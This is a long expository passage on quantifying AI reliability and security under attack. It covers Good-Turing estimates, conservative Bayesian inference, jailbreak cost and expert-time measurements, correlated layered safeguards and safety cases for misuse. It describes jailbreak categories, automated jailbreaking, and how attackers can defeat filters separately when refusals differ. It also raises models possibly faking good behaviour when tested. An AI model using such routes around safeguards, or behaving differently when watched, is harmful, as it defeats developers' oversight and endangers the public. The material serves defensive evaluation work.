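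Suppose testers try the travel agent on 10,000 requests, chosen at random from the sort it will receive, and sort its failures into kinds. It often mixes up two airports in the same city, and it once booked a hotel in Lisbon, Ohio. If 40 kinds of failure have each occurred exactly once, the Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next trial shows a new kind of failure is:

40 / 10,000 = 0.4%

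To see why this works, suppose the testers removed one trial and compared it with the other 9,999. It would show a new kind of failure only if that kind occurred just once in all 10,000 trials. Repeating this for every trial would find 40 that did. The next trial is in almost the same position as the removed one, so the chance that it shows a new kind of failure is about 40 in 10,000.

More exactly, suppose failure of kind i has probability pᵢ in each trial. After n trials, the expected number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by n, is the sum over all kinds of:

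pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹

Each term is the chance that the first n − 1 trials miss kind i and trial n shows it. The sum is therefore the expected chance that trial n shows a new kind of failure. Nobody needs to know what the unseen kinds are or how many there are.

The estimate can also show whether fixing known failures is likely to help. Koopman's two systems, one with 100 faults and the other with 100,000, both fail about once in a million requests. After a billion requests, each has failed about 1,000 times. In the first, each fault has appeared about ten times and probably none has appeared just once, so the estimate is close to zero. In the second, about 990 faults have appeared exactly once, so the estimate is about one in a million. This is the system's whole failure rate, so nearly every future failure will be of a new kind.

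The estimate depends on what testers count as one kind of mistake. If they group all mistakes about places together, fewer kinds will have been seen only once, and the estimate will fall even though the agent has not changed.

### Böhme's use of the estimate in software testing

If testers have seen no failures, they have seen no kind of failure exactly once, so the estimate is zero, which is too optimistic. Böhme, who borrowed the method from ecologists estimating how many species they have not yet found, avoids this by counting harmless behaviour too. Each path an input takes through a program counts as a kind, and a crash on a path counts as a different kind from a harmless run. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains that the chance of seeing any new kind is then an upper bound on the chance of a first error.

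Böhme ran a fuzzer on libjpeg-turbo, a library that many browsers use to read pictures. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths had appeared exactly once, so the estimated chance that the next input would take a new path was about 7 in a million. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, only 95 paths had appeared exactly once, and the estimate fell below one in a million. The fuzzer ran for a week and found no crashes.

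These figures apply only to inputs that the fuzzer could generate, but an attacker can write a picture file by hand. Fuzzers also use what they have found to choose what to try next, so their trials are not independent. After 12 hours, a related formula gave an estimate of 447² / (2 × 70), or about 1,400, paths still to be found, where 70 is the number of paths seen exactly twice. By the end of the week, the fuzzer had found only about 450 more, and the estimate of those remaining was 16.

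That error was on the cautious side, but other errors may not be. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025) cites later research which found that existing methods significantly underestimate the risk of undiscovered bugs for fuzzers of this type.

### Forecasting rare answers from language models

A language model may answer the same question differently each time, so a test that asks each question once can miss a dangerous answer. If each request has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a dangerous answer, 10,000 requests have a 63 per cent chance of producing at least one.

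In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure the probability that each question brings out a particular behaviour, even when that probability is tiny. They then use the highest probabilities in a small test to forecast the highest probability in a much larger set of questions. If p is the highest probability in a set, they find that −log p tends to shrink by a constant factor each time the number of questions grows tenfold.

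Suppose the worst question in 100 produces the behaviour with probability 10⁻⁶, and the worst in 1,000 with probability 10⁻⁴. If the exponent keeps shrinking by a third for each tenfold increase in the number of questions, the worst question in 10,000 will have a probability of about 10⁻²·⁷, or 0.2 per cent, and the worst in 100,000 about 1.7 per cent. A developer could therefore predict the danger before any test produced a harmful answer.

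Jones and colleagues tested this kind of forecasting on requests for instructions for making dangerous substances. When they used 900 questions to forecast the worst result among 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their tests of this kind, the average error was a factor of about 50. The method underestimated the true value 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method. The largest sets they tested were about 1,000 times the size of the initial sample.

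The forecasts cover unlisted questions, but only for behaviour that has been defined. Like Good-Turing estimates, they depend on future inputs resembling the sample, so attackers can make the forecasts useless by changing what they send.

### What would settle the matter for the travel agent

The company could test the claim that the travel agent can never spend more than £1,200 by searching for every way that money can leave, including stored card numbers and staff who can override the limit. A single route around the payment service would refute the claim. The company could also let a red team write the model's outputs directly, much as the organisers gave attackers the helicopter's camera software.

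The company should also check that the limit is enforced. *Bounded Loops* (2026) reports that its authors' software for limiting agents' spending had a defect even though everything an operator could inspect was correct. They recommend asking which test would fail if somebody deleted the code that enforces the limit. If none would, the tests are not checking the limit.

To check the list of harms, two teams could do STPA separately. If each finds 20 hazards and 18 appear on both lists, the estimate used earlier for software flaws suggests about 22 in total. If only five appear on both, it suggests 80, and the company should keep looking. Dykstra recommends keeping a register of what remains unknown, so that someone is responsible for each gap.

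Testers can check a Good-Turing estimate by sending more requests. If the estimate is 0.4 per cent, another 10,000 similar requests should reveal no more than about 40 new kinds of failure. If 200 appear, the new requests probably differ from the old ones, or the testers are sorting failures differently.

None of these methods can show that the agent will choose a sensible hotel when the websites contain false information. The company can accept that it may waste £1,200, or it can have a person approve the hotel.

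The hospital could limit its agent similarly. A doctor could enter a safe dose range for each patient, rather than one maximum for everybody, and an ordinary program could reject any dose outside that range. An attack that nobody had listed could then change the dose only within the range. For some patients, the right dose may change so quickly that any range wide enough to be useful would include a fatal dose. A nurse should keep setting the pump for those patients.

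## Whether a failure rate can be stated when an attacker chooses the inputs

The hospital could run its dosing agent on 10,000 past cases and count the wrong doses. When failures are accidental, engineers can calculate a failure rate from that count, and they know how little even a perfect score proves. Most of these calculations, though not all, are invalid when an attacker chooses the inputs.

### Testing for accidental failures

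According to Bloomfield and Rushby, if a system has run for n hours without failing, and nobody knows anything else about it, the chance that it will run for another n hours without failing is about 50 per cent.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, explain where the rule comes from. Suppose a system fails at random at a constant rate λ, so that its chance of surviving t hours is e^(−λt). Nobody knows λ. One way to represent an observer with no prior opinion is to treat every value of λ as equally likely. After t₀ hours without a failure, high values of λ have become less credible. The chance of surviving another t hours is therefore an average over all values of λ, in which each value counts in proportion to its chance of having produced the first t₀ hours:

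∫ e^(−λ(t₀ + t)) dλ ÷ ∫ e^(−λt₀) dλ = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

If a system has run for t₀ hours without a failure, its chance of surviving another t₀ hours is one half. After 1,000 hours without a failure, its chance of surviving the next 9,000 is 10 per cent.

This makes very low failure rates impossible to test directly. Aviation rules require failures that would prevent an aircraft from flying and landing safely to be so rare that nobody expects one in the whole life of an aircraft type. Bloomfield and Rushby put this at about one failure in a billion hours. For even odds that a system will run for a billion hours without failure, engineers would need to test it for a billion hours, or about 115,000 years. Testing a thousand copies at once would still take more than a century. The target is reasonable, because Littlewood and Strigini calculate that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met it would still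 have about a 10 per cent chance of one such failure in 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

Fixing faults as they appear helps less and less, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first. Littlewood and Strigini give figures from the testing of a command and control system. After 40 failures and 6,380 units of running time, the estimated average time to the next failure was 289 units. After 130 failures and 74,364 units, it was 1,054. Nearly 12 times as much testing had increased the estimate less than fourfold. In some other large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

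Testing can show that a system meets a modest target, such as one failure in 1,000 uses. But Bloomfield and Rushby warn that the tests must be a random sample of the situations the system will meet in real use, and that there must be a way to tell correctly whether the system passed each test.

### What prior confidence adds

The 50 per cent rule applies when nobody knows anything else about the system. Engineers who have examined its design or proved parts of it correct know more. Bloomfield and Rushby say that if these engineers are 95 per cent confident that the system has no faults, n hours without failure make it likely that the next 10n hours will be failure-free too. The method behind this is called conservative Bayesian inference.

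Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, show how it works. Let P be the probability that the software has no faults, and let q be the chance that it fails on any one use if it does have faults. After s uses without failure, the chance of t more is:

[P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^(s + t)] / [P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^s]

The denominator is the chance of passing the test, and the numerator is the chance of passing it and then surviving the t further uses.

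Nobody knows q, so Strigini and Povyakalo choose the value that gives the worst answer. This value is low enough that faulty software could plausibly have passed the test, but high enough that it could plausibly fail later. When P is 0.95 and t is ten times s, faulty software with this q would have had a 78 per cent chance of passing the test but only a 9 per cent chance of surviving the future uses. If the test lasted 10,000 hours, such software would fail about once in 41,000 hours. Even in this worst case, the chance of no failure in the next 100,000 hours is about 96 per cent. The earlier formula, which doesn't use the prior confidence, gives 1/11, or 9 per cent.

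Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, argue that this is how aircraft software certification really works, although the regulations do not describe it that way. An aircraft type might make only 1,000 test flights before certification, but 100 million or more flights in service. At the start, regulators need confidence only in the first few months of service, when few of the aircraft are flying. If those months pass without a failure, they count as further testing and support a prediction for a longer period and a larger fleet.

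Philip Koopman objects that this exposes early passengers to more risk than later ones. Bloomfield and Rushby agree that the estimated risk is higher at first, but reply that it is always low enough to be acceptable. The safety record supports them. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) says that no modern aircraft has had an accident because engineers wrongly concluded that software met its safety requirements. The accidents came from mistakes in the requirements, as in the two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX.

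Justifying the 95 per cent is the hard part. Littlewood and Strigini consider a company that relies on its track record. If its methods have succeeded on all n previous projects, and there was no prior opinion about them, the chance that they will succeed on the next is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Reaching 95 per cent takes 18 successes in a row, on projects similar enough to count as evidence. Strigini and Povyakalo add that the earlier products may have had faults that have not come to light.

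For a large language model, P is close to zero, because its developers have usually found inputs that make it misbehave. If P is zero, the formula reduces to (1 − q)^t, which the worst choice of q makes arbitrarily small. Conservative inference then guarantees nothing, however many tests the model has passed.

All these calculations also hold only if future use resembles the test. An update, a new kind of user, a slow build-up of stored data or tests that are too much alike can break that resemblance. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) concludes that, when the other evidence is weak, a long run of successes can eventually lower a cautious assessor's confidence. The successes may mean that the software is reliable, or that each test was so like the last that it added little. If the hospital's 10,000 past cases were nearly all healthy adults on the same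 drug, a perfect score would be little evidence of how the software would handle a premature baby.

### What an attacker changes

*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako, 2025) extends conservative inference to wider sets of prior beliefs, but still treats failures as a Bernoulli process, in which each use has the same chance of failing, whatever happened before. Accidental failures often come close to this pattern.

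Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues explain in *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security* (1993) why attacks do not follow a stable pattern. A hospital's patients next month will probably resemble this month's, but attackers drop methods that fail and look for better ones. They may also invent new attacks and learn from each other. Once an attacker has found a vulnerability, using it again may take hardly any effort, so breaches tend to come in clusters.

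Suppose a test finds that hidden instructions hijack an email assistant in 1 per cent of attempts. If each attempt independently has a 1 per cent chance of success, the probability that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 per cent. After 500 attempts, it is more than 99 per cent.

But the same 1 per cent could describe three very different assistants:

| What produces the 1 per cent | Chance of hijacking one chosen user with 100 different messages | Users hijacked if the attacker practises first, then writes once to each of 1,000 users |
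|---|---|---|
| Every message works 1 per cent of the time | 63% | About 10 |
| One message in 100 works every time | 63% | 1,000 |
| One user in 100 has settings that let every message through | 1% | About 10 |

If some messages work every time, the attacker needs about 100 attempts on average to find one, and can then succeed 100 per cent of the time by reusing it. The attacker can make all these attempts on a private copy of the assistant, where the developer may never see them.

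A single average does not show the difference between these assistants, but testers can tell them apart by sending the same message many times and by sending many messages to the same user.

A low failure rate can make a weak system look strong. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, made 1.8 million attempts to break the safeguards of 22 models. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* reports that AISI found more than 62,000 harmful responses, about 3.4 per cent of the attempts. The models resisted more than 96 per cent of the attempts, yet the safeguards of all 22 failed. If each attempt independently had a 3.4 per cent chance of success, an attacker would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts.

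Automation lets an attacker make large numbers of attempts with little effort. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* describes AISI's testers asking a chatbot how to make a biological weapon. The chatbot refused, so they had a program send it thousands of prompts, and eventually it answered.

### Effort instead of time

Littlewood and colleagues proposed measuring how much effort a breach takes. Time is the wrong unit, because a server that nobody attacks may run for years without a breach. Effort includes an attacker's money, working hours and skill, as well as practice on a different system. It also covers attacks that take almost no time, such as a bribe.

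Let E be the effort needed for the next breach. The security of the system is then a function:

R(e) = the probability that E is greater than e

If R is 0.9 at 100 hours, for example, the system has a 90 per cent chance of withstanding an attacker who spends 100 hours on it. This corresponds to the chance of running for a given number of hours without an accidental failure.

The simplest assumption is that each hour of attack has the same chance of success, so the probability that a system withstands effort e is R(e) = exp(−e/m), where m is the average effort needed to breach it. Littlewood and colleagues weren't sure this was right. Attackers probably try their best ideas first, which would make later hours less productive, but they also learn about the system as they go, which would have the opposite effect. The two effects might cancel out, but nobody had measured them. The assumption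 also implies that 100 people who each spend an hour are as dangerous as one person who spends 100 hours, which seems doubtful if the 100 people all try the same obvious things.

Even a failed attack can be valuable, because an attacker who has ruled out half the possible passwords can sell that knowledge to someone who then needs less effort to get in. Littlewood and colleagues suggested experiments in which volunteers attack a real system while researchers record their effort. *Data Collection for Security Fault Forecasting* (Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues, 1993) reported on a pilot experiment to collect such data.

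### The price of a jailbreak

Researchers now measure the effort needed to jailbreak AI models in a similar way. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) measured this effort in money for FAR.AI, a research non-profit. They collected 67 techniques, such as role-play, false claims of authority and writing a request in code, mostly from public sources. These can be combined into more than 100 million attacks.

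In July 2026 they tried 1,000 random combinations and 500 chosen with expert guidance on four leading models. The requests covered five fields: chemical weapons, biological weapons, nuclear and radiological weapons, explosive weapons, and hacking. They called a jailbreak universal if it worked on more than 75 per cent of the requests in at least one field.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert-guided attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
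|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

Every model faced the same attacks, so these figures are good evidence that some models are much harder to break than others. The figures also depend heavily on the attacker. With expert guidance, the share of attacks on Grok 4.5 that were universal jailbreaks rose from 6 to 77 per cent.

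If the 1,000 random attacks were a fair sample, finding no universal jailbreak among them is still compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a true share of up to 0.3 per cent, or 300,000 of the 100 million combinations. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to the model's replies, which are often more powerful.

Other attackers have done better than FAR.AI. FAR.AI also found no universal jailbreaks in its tests of GPT-5.5, the predecessor of GPT-5.6 Sol. But Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI's experts found one that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI may have strengthened the safeguards between the two tests, but the difference in attackers alone could explain the results. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, someone has since got help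 with cyberattacks from GPT-5.6 Sol.

The $14,000 figure is therefore a lower limit only for an attacker who uses this toolkit in this way. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI acknowledges that its headline figures assume a low-effort attacker and that a model with no universal jailbreak "is not certified secure".

### Hours of expert work

The AI Security Institute measures attack effort by how long its own experts work. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two models released six months apart. On the first, an expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known universal jailbreak for biological weapons. On the second, the experts had to invent a new one, which took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long.

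The time needed to get past a model's safeguards varies a great deal between developers and subjects. *State of Jailbreaks* gives a range of about 30 minutes to five hours for the latest models from different companies. More recently, The Indian Express reported in May 2026 that AISI's team had got hacking advice from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model in about six hours. This doesn't mean that safeguards had weakened since the seven-hour result, which was for biology, a subject usually better defended than hacking. More capable models are not necessarily harder to break. In data from a public competition, AISI found that differences in capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in how well models resisted attack.

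A single success gives only a rough idea of the average time to success. If each hour of attack has the same chance of success, one jailbreak found after seven hours gives a 95 per cent confidence interval for that average of about 2 to 280 hours. AISI would need several teams to attack the same model separately before anyone could estimate R(e).

It is also unclear how many hours other attackers would need. For one test, OpenAI gave AISI unreleased versions of its safeguards, showed it the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations, and switched off some protections so the testers could study the others separately. It also suspended some enforcement during the tests. A criminal would have none of these advantages and might lose an account after a few suspicious requests, so would probably need longer.

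In February 2026, the AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Someone with a program like this may need to put in very few hours themselves, so developers should report computing costs and the number of attempts alongside expert time.

### When safeguards fail together

A harmful request to a chatbot may have to get past the model's own training, a filter on requests and a filter on answers. If two safeguards each miss 10 per cent of attacks, it is tempting to multiply the two figures and conclude that only 1 per cent get past both. The correct calculation is:

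P(both miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses, given that A has missed)

Suppose defences A and B each miss 10 per cent of attacks. If B does just as well on the attacks that A misses as on any others, 1 per cent of attacks get past both. If B misses exactly the same attacks as A, 10 per cent get past both, and B adds nothing. If B catches everything that A misses, none do. The two separate miss rates aren't enough to tell which of these is true.

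Long before AI safeguards existed, software engineers studied this question by having separate teams write programs for the same task. Littlewood and Strigini report that using several such programs together made a system more reliable, but much less so than if the programs had failed independently. Different teams sometimes make similar mistakes. Even when they don't, some inputs are hard for every team, so if one program fails on an input, another is more likely to fail on it too.

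The same thing can happen with safeguards. Suppose 80 per cent of attacks are easy and both safeguards always catch them. The other 20 per cent are hard, and each safeguard misses half of those, independently of the other. Each then misses 10 per cent of all attacks. Both miss a quarter of the hard ones, which is 5 per cent of all attacks and five times what simple multiplication suggests. In general:

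P(both miss) = (average miss rate)² + variance of the miss rate from one attack to another

In the example, this is 0.01 + 0.04. The more the attacks differ in difficulty, the more often the safeguards fail together.

An attacker can make this worse by using only hard attacks. Each attempt then has a 25 per cent chance of getting past both safeguards, and the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is 94 per cent. The original figures of 10 per cent were correct for the test, but they averaged in many easy attacks that a skilled attacker would not make.

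Attackers may also be able to defeat layers one at a time. Suppose it takes about 100 attempts to find wording that gets past one filter and another 100 to find a trick that gets past the other, and that the two can be combined in one message. If the system gives the same refusal whichever filter blocked the message, the attacker has to get both right at once, which could take 10,000 attempts (100 × 100). If the refusals differ, the attacker can work on each filter separately and needs only about 200. Developers can therefore make layers more effective by not revealing which one blocked a request. AISI's testers could study OpenAI's protections separately, which is another reason an outsider might need longer.

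Tests on real AI models show that layered safeguards help. AISI says that its experts needed more time to find jailbreaks after several companies added layers. FAR.AI credits the results of the two strongest models in its test to more than a year of investment in layered defences. But AISI still found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini call the assumption of independent failures "unrealistic" in *Assessing the Reliability of Diverse Fault-Tolerant Systems*, and nothing in the AI results suggests that developers can safely assume it. Developers should attack all the layers together and report how often that succeeds.

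Some layers help by limiting the number of attempts. OpenAI says it applies stricter safeguards to accounts it considers higher risk. If a company closes an account after five failed attacks, and each attack has an independent 1 per cent chance of success, the attacker has about a 5 per cent chance of succeeding with each account, compared with 63 per cent over 100 attempts. This protection depends on how well the company notices failed attacks and stops the same person from opening 20 accounts.

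### Numbers that hold against an attacker

Conservative inference remains partly valid under attack. Strigini and Povyakalo point out that whether software has any faults does not depend on how often each kind of input occurs, so an attacker cannot change it by choosing the inputs. P, the probability that the software has no faults, therefore still applies, but past uses without failure no longer add much to it.

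Suppose the hospital uses an ordinary program to keep each dose within the range a doctor has set, and its engineers have good grounds to be 95 per cent confident the program has no flaws. They can then claim at least a 95 per cent chance that it will withstand any number of attacks, as long as attackers can only send it inputs of the kinds the engineers considered. They can't make a similar claim about the AI model.

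The remaining 5 per cent is the chance that the program has a flaw, not a failure rate. If 1,000 hospitals use the same program, there is a 95 per cent chance that it protects them all. Otherwise they all have the same flaw, and one skilled attacker might be able to exploit it everywhere, so one shouldn't expect attackers to succeed at just 50 of them.

A hospital manager may still want to know how many successful attacks to expect each year. Littlewood and colleagues explain that this takes two separate estimates: how much effort a breach requires, and how much effort attackers will spend. If a breach takes seven hours on average, attackers who spend 70 hours a year on the hospital will succeed about ten times, and attackers who spend 7,000 hours will succeed about 1,000 times. Testers can estimate the effort per breach, but no test of the system can measure how much effort attackers will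 spend, because that depends on what they hope to gain, who they are and which other targets look easier.

So a developer can defend several kinds of number, but each holds only for certain attackers and for a limited time:

| Number | Attackers for whom it holds | What would make it out of date |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate in ordinary use | None | A change in the software or in how people use it |
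| Confidence that a guard has no flaws | Anyone limited to the inputs that the claim covers | A change to the guard, or a way round it |
| Success rate over a stated number of attempts | Those with similar methods and no more attempts | A better method of attack |
| Cost or expert time for a universal jailbreak | Those with similar skills, tools and access | Better or cheaper tools |

The last two can go out of date quickly. In 2026 AISI spent five months building a simulated company network, called Zero Energy, as its hardest hacking test so far. AISI predicted that no model released that year could break in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts. The fastest took just over five hours and cost about $50. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model, had failed every time.

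Nobody was defending Zero Energy, so in that respect it was easier to attack than a real network. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* adds that the models ran without the safeguards that normally stop them from helping with attacks. Still, anyone who had estimated the cost of such a break-in from the older model's failures would have been badly wrong. Engadget reports that the NCSC now advises organisations to treat any analysis of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as outdated, and by that standard AISI's seven-hour figure already needs replacing.

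## What safety cases and laws ask developers to show

A developer who claims that a system keeps working under attack has to specify what function it will keep performing, how far the service may degrade, and what kinds of attackers the claim covers. Otherwise nobody can test the claim, because the developer can dismiss any successful attack as outside its scope.

### Stating the function

A claim about how an autopilot will behave under attack needs only a few sentences. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a mode that holds an aircraft's altitude within some range. If the range is 200 feet either side of the altitude the pilot selects, the engineers could claim that the aircraft will stay within it whatever messages an attacker sends from the passengers' wi-fi. They could add that if the autopilot can't do this, it will sound an alarm and hand control to the pilot within a second.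 The second claim states what degradation is acceptable, and a red team can test both.

The hazards are equally specific, such as the aircraft's nose pitching down without a command. Regulators also assess software in context. The US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft, engines and propellers, and considers software only as part of a specific function in a specific aircraft.

The developer of a general assistant doesn't know whether a customer will use it to plan a holiday or to check the dose of a drug. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore think that whoever builds an application on the model has to describe the application's surroundings, requirements and hazards. The assistant's own function is also hard to state. "Do what the user asks" is too broad, because an assistant that explains how to make a poison after a jailbreak has done what its user asked. "Help people without helping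 them do harm" is closer, but sensible people could disagree about whether a particular answer meets it.

AI developers might usefully borrow a method from nuclear engineers, who define the worst events that a plant must withstand, such as the largest credible tsunami, and design for those. A developer could promise that its system will withstand any attacker who has no inside access and spends less than 100 hours on the attack. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that it may be difficult to list enough such events for AI, because the threats differ in so many ways.

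Developers can also promise only that one named kind of harm will stay rare, without promising that the system will perform its general function. This is much easier to state, but it is only half of a claim about service under attack, because an assistant that refused every request would satisfy it.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

An assurance case is a structured argument that links a top claim to evidence through intermediate claims. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) quotes the British defence ministry's definition of a safety case, which requires an argument that a system is "safe for a given application in a given environment". Anyone who follows this definition has to state the application before arguing that the system is safe.

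As Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, explain, a claim is a statement that is either true or false, evidence is something that establishes facts, and an argument is the reasoning that connects them. A case for the travel agent with a £1,200 budget might look like this:

- **Top claim:** the agent cannot spend more than £1,200 on a trip.
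- **Lower claims:** the payment service never pays out more than £1,200 for a trip, and no money can leave except through that service.
- **Evidence:** a proof about the payment service's code, and an audit of every card and password that the agent could reach.

Bloomfield and Rushby have developed a stricter form of assurance case called Assurance 2.0. Each step should generally be deductive, meaning that if the lower claims are true, the higher one must be too. The travel case passes this test, but it wouldn't without the claim that money can't leave any other way.

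A defeater is a reason to doubt some part of a case. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a claim that a drone can fly safely in the current wind, with the defeater "unless there is unexpected turbulence higher up". In the travel case, a defeater might be "unless the hotel has kept the card number". The engineers can refute it by using a card with its own limit, or record it as an accepted risk.

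Assurance 2.0 also separates measurements from the conclusions people want to draw from them. For example, a red team may find that none of its 10,000 attempts succeeded, but the useful claim is that criminals will not succeed. Getting from the measurement to that claim requires a theory of how the red team's attempts relate to the criminals'. Bloomfield and Rushby think AI evaluation lacks such theories.

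A red team's failure to break a safeguard is strong evidence only if the team would probably have broken a weak one. Suppose a company is 50 per cent confident that its safeguard is strong before a red team tries and fails to break it. If the team would fail against 99 per cent of strong safeguards and 90 per cent of weak ones, the company's confidence should rise only to 52 per cent. If the team would fail against just 10 per cent of weak ones, the company should raise its confidence to 91 per cent.

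### A safety case for safeguards against misuse

The simplest safety case for an AI model is that it isn't capable of the harm in question. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) considers a hypothetical developer who can't argue this, because its assistant could give real help to somebody planning a large-scale attack. The developer therefore has to base its safety case on the safeguards.

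The top claim is that the assistant does not raise the risk of a certain class of harm above a threshold, T, which might be an expected number of deaths a year. It depends on three lower claims:

1. The only way the assistant could raise the risk that far is by helping novices along one particular pathway, such as making a certain weapon.
2. The risk from that pathway stays below T as long as the safeguards are in place and the developer follows its own policies.
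3. The developer will keep the safeguards in place.

A novice here is someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. An attempt counts only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it. Clymer and colleagues expect people to find holes in the safeguards.

**Red-team evidence.** Experts write a set of harmful requests that represent the pathway. Red-team members then try to get the assistant to answer them, and the developer grades each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as much help as the assistant would give without safeguards). The grades produce a curve for each member, showing how many requests the assistant had fulfilled for them after each hour of trying.

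Banning the red team's accounts would interrupt the test, so the developer tells testers when they would have been banned and adds time to their score. A separate team estimates how much time to add by trying to get around the identity checks on new accounts. Experts then adjust that estimate for illegal methods that the team can't use.

**From effort to risk.** The developer now has to turn hours of effort into expected harm. Let a be the number of attempts a year, D the average damage from a successful one, f(t) the distribution of how long people keep trying, and p(t) the chance of success after time t. Then:

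risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

The developer calculates this once for a world without the assistant and once for a world with it. The difference is the risk that the assistant adds.

Safeguards change p(t) by slowing people down. If a novice makes Q useful requests a day, r requests take r/Q days without safeguards. With safeguards, the novice also spends E(r) days getting round them, where E(r) comes from the red team's curves. Clymer and colleagues assume that the novice ends up with the same chance of success, only later:

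p_with safeguards(r/Q + E(r)) = p_without safeguards(r/Q)

In an invented example, twenty people a year make an attempt. Ten give up after 30 days and ten after 90. The safeguards add two days of jailbreaking to every day of useful work, so someone who stops after 30 days has done only ten days' useful work, and someone who stops after 90 has done only 30.

| | Chance of success in 30 days | Chance of success in 90 days | Expected successes a year |
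|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.011 |
| Assistant without safeguards | 0.5% | 1.5% | 0.2 |
| Assistant with safeguards | 0.05% | 0.5% | 0.055 |

The assistant adds 0.189 successful attacks a year without safeguards (about one every five years) and 0.044 with them (about one every 23 years). Whether the rate with safeguards is acceptable depends on D and T.

The result depends heavily on how E(r) grows. In this example the novice has to keep spending time on every answer, but a universal jailbreak takes time to find only once. If a novice found one in seven hours, as government experts did with one model, and it kept working, the novice would lose less than a day of a 90-day attempt, and the safeguards would prevent almost nothing. The safety case therefore relies on making jailbreaks stop working. The hypothetical developer bans suspicious accounts, updates the safeguards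 every 24 hours, and buys jailbreaks on the black market if they become cheap enough for a novice.

The red team keeps working after release and may use anything it finds online. If the estimated risk is heading towards T, the developer has one month to improve the safeguards or restrict access.

Clymer and colleagues checked whether a month is fast enough by simulating a sudden collapse, in which a universal jailbreak appears and the safeguards stop working altogether. With their example settings, the risk took three months to pass the threshold, because novices need a long time to complete an attempt. The same policy would fail against an attack that takes only a few days, a problem they leave open.

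They call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. For several important steps, including the model's assumptions and most of its numbers, they list only expert judgement as evidence. The simulation also assumes that a new jailbreak doesn't change how many people attempt misuse, although a famous one might well attract more.

The case has to show that the model behaves in tests as it will in use. Clymer and colleagues argued in 2025 that language models did not seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety testing. That evidence is now weaker, because Anthropic has since reported that two of its newest models suspect more often than its other recent ones that they are being tested. This doesn't show that the models fake their results, but a developer making this case today would need better evidence.

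### Arguments that confirm what their writers want

Nancy Leveson, the MIT engineer who developed STPA, is a prominent critic of safety cases. She warns that people who have to argue that a system is safe will look for supporting evidence and overlook evidence against it. The developer usually writes the safety case, and often can't sell the product until someone accepts the case.

Bloomfield and Rushby, who helped to invent structured safety cases, largely agree. They name complacency and confirmation bias as the main hazards in assurance, and find that people often use assurance cases with too little scepticism. In their remedy, Assurance 2.0, reviewers attach doubts, called defeaters, to any part of the argument, and the case isn't finished until its writers have refuted each one or accepted the risk. Refuted defeaters stay in the record so that a later reviewer with the same doubt can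 see the answer. Critics can write a counter-case for the opposite conclusion. The writers can also start from the claim that the system is unsafe and try to refute it.

The standard for accepting a conclusion is that nobody involved can think of new information that would change their minds. A claim that a chatbot's safeguards will hold for a year could hardly meet this standard, because anyone can imagine a new jailbreak appearing next week. Clymer and colleagues' claim has a better chance because it already allows for new jailbreaks. A critic could overturn it only by describing a jailbreak that causes serious harm before the developer can respond.

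Doubts about individual steps also add up. Clymer and colleagues' case has about ten claims at its lowest levels. If a reviewer is 95 per cent confident in each, the doubts could total 50 per cent, so the reviewer can safely claim only 50 per cent confidence in the conclusion. To claim 95 per cent confidence in the conclusion, the reviewer would need 99.5 per cent confidence in each claim. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend conservative calculations of this kind.

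Documenting defeaters can become a formality. Gohar and colleagues reviewed 46 papers and report that engineers document defeaters poorly and inconsistently, which makes it possible to game an audit and project false confidence. They propose a standard card for each defeater that records who raised it, when and why, which part of the system it affects, and what risk remains after the remedy. They have tried the cards on two systems but have not yet tested them with users.

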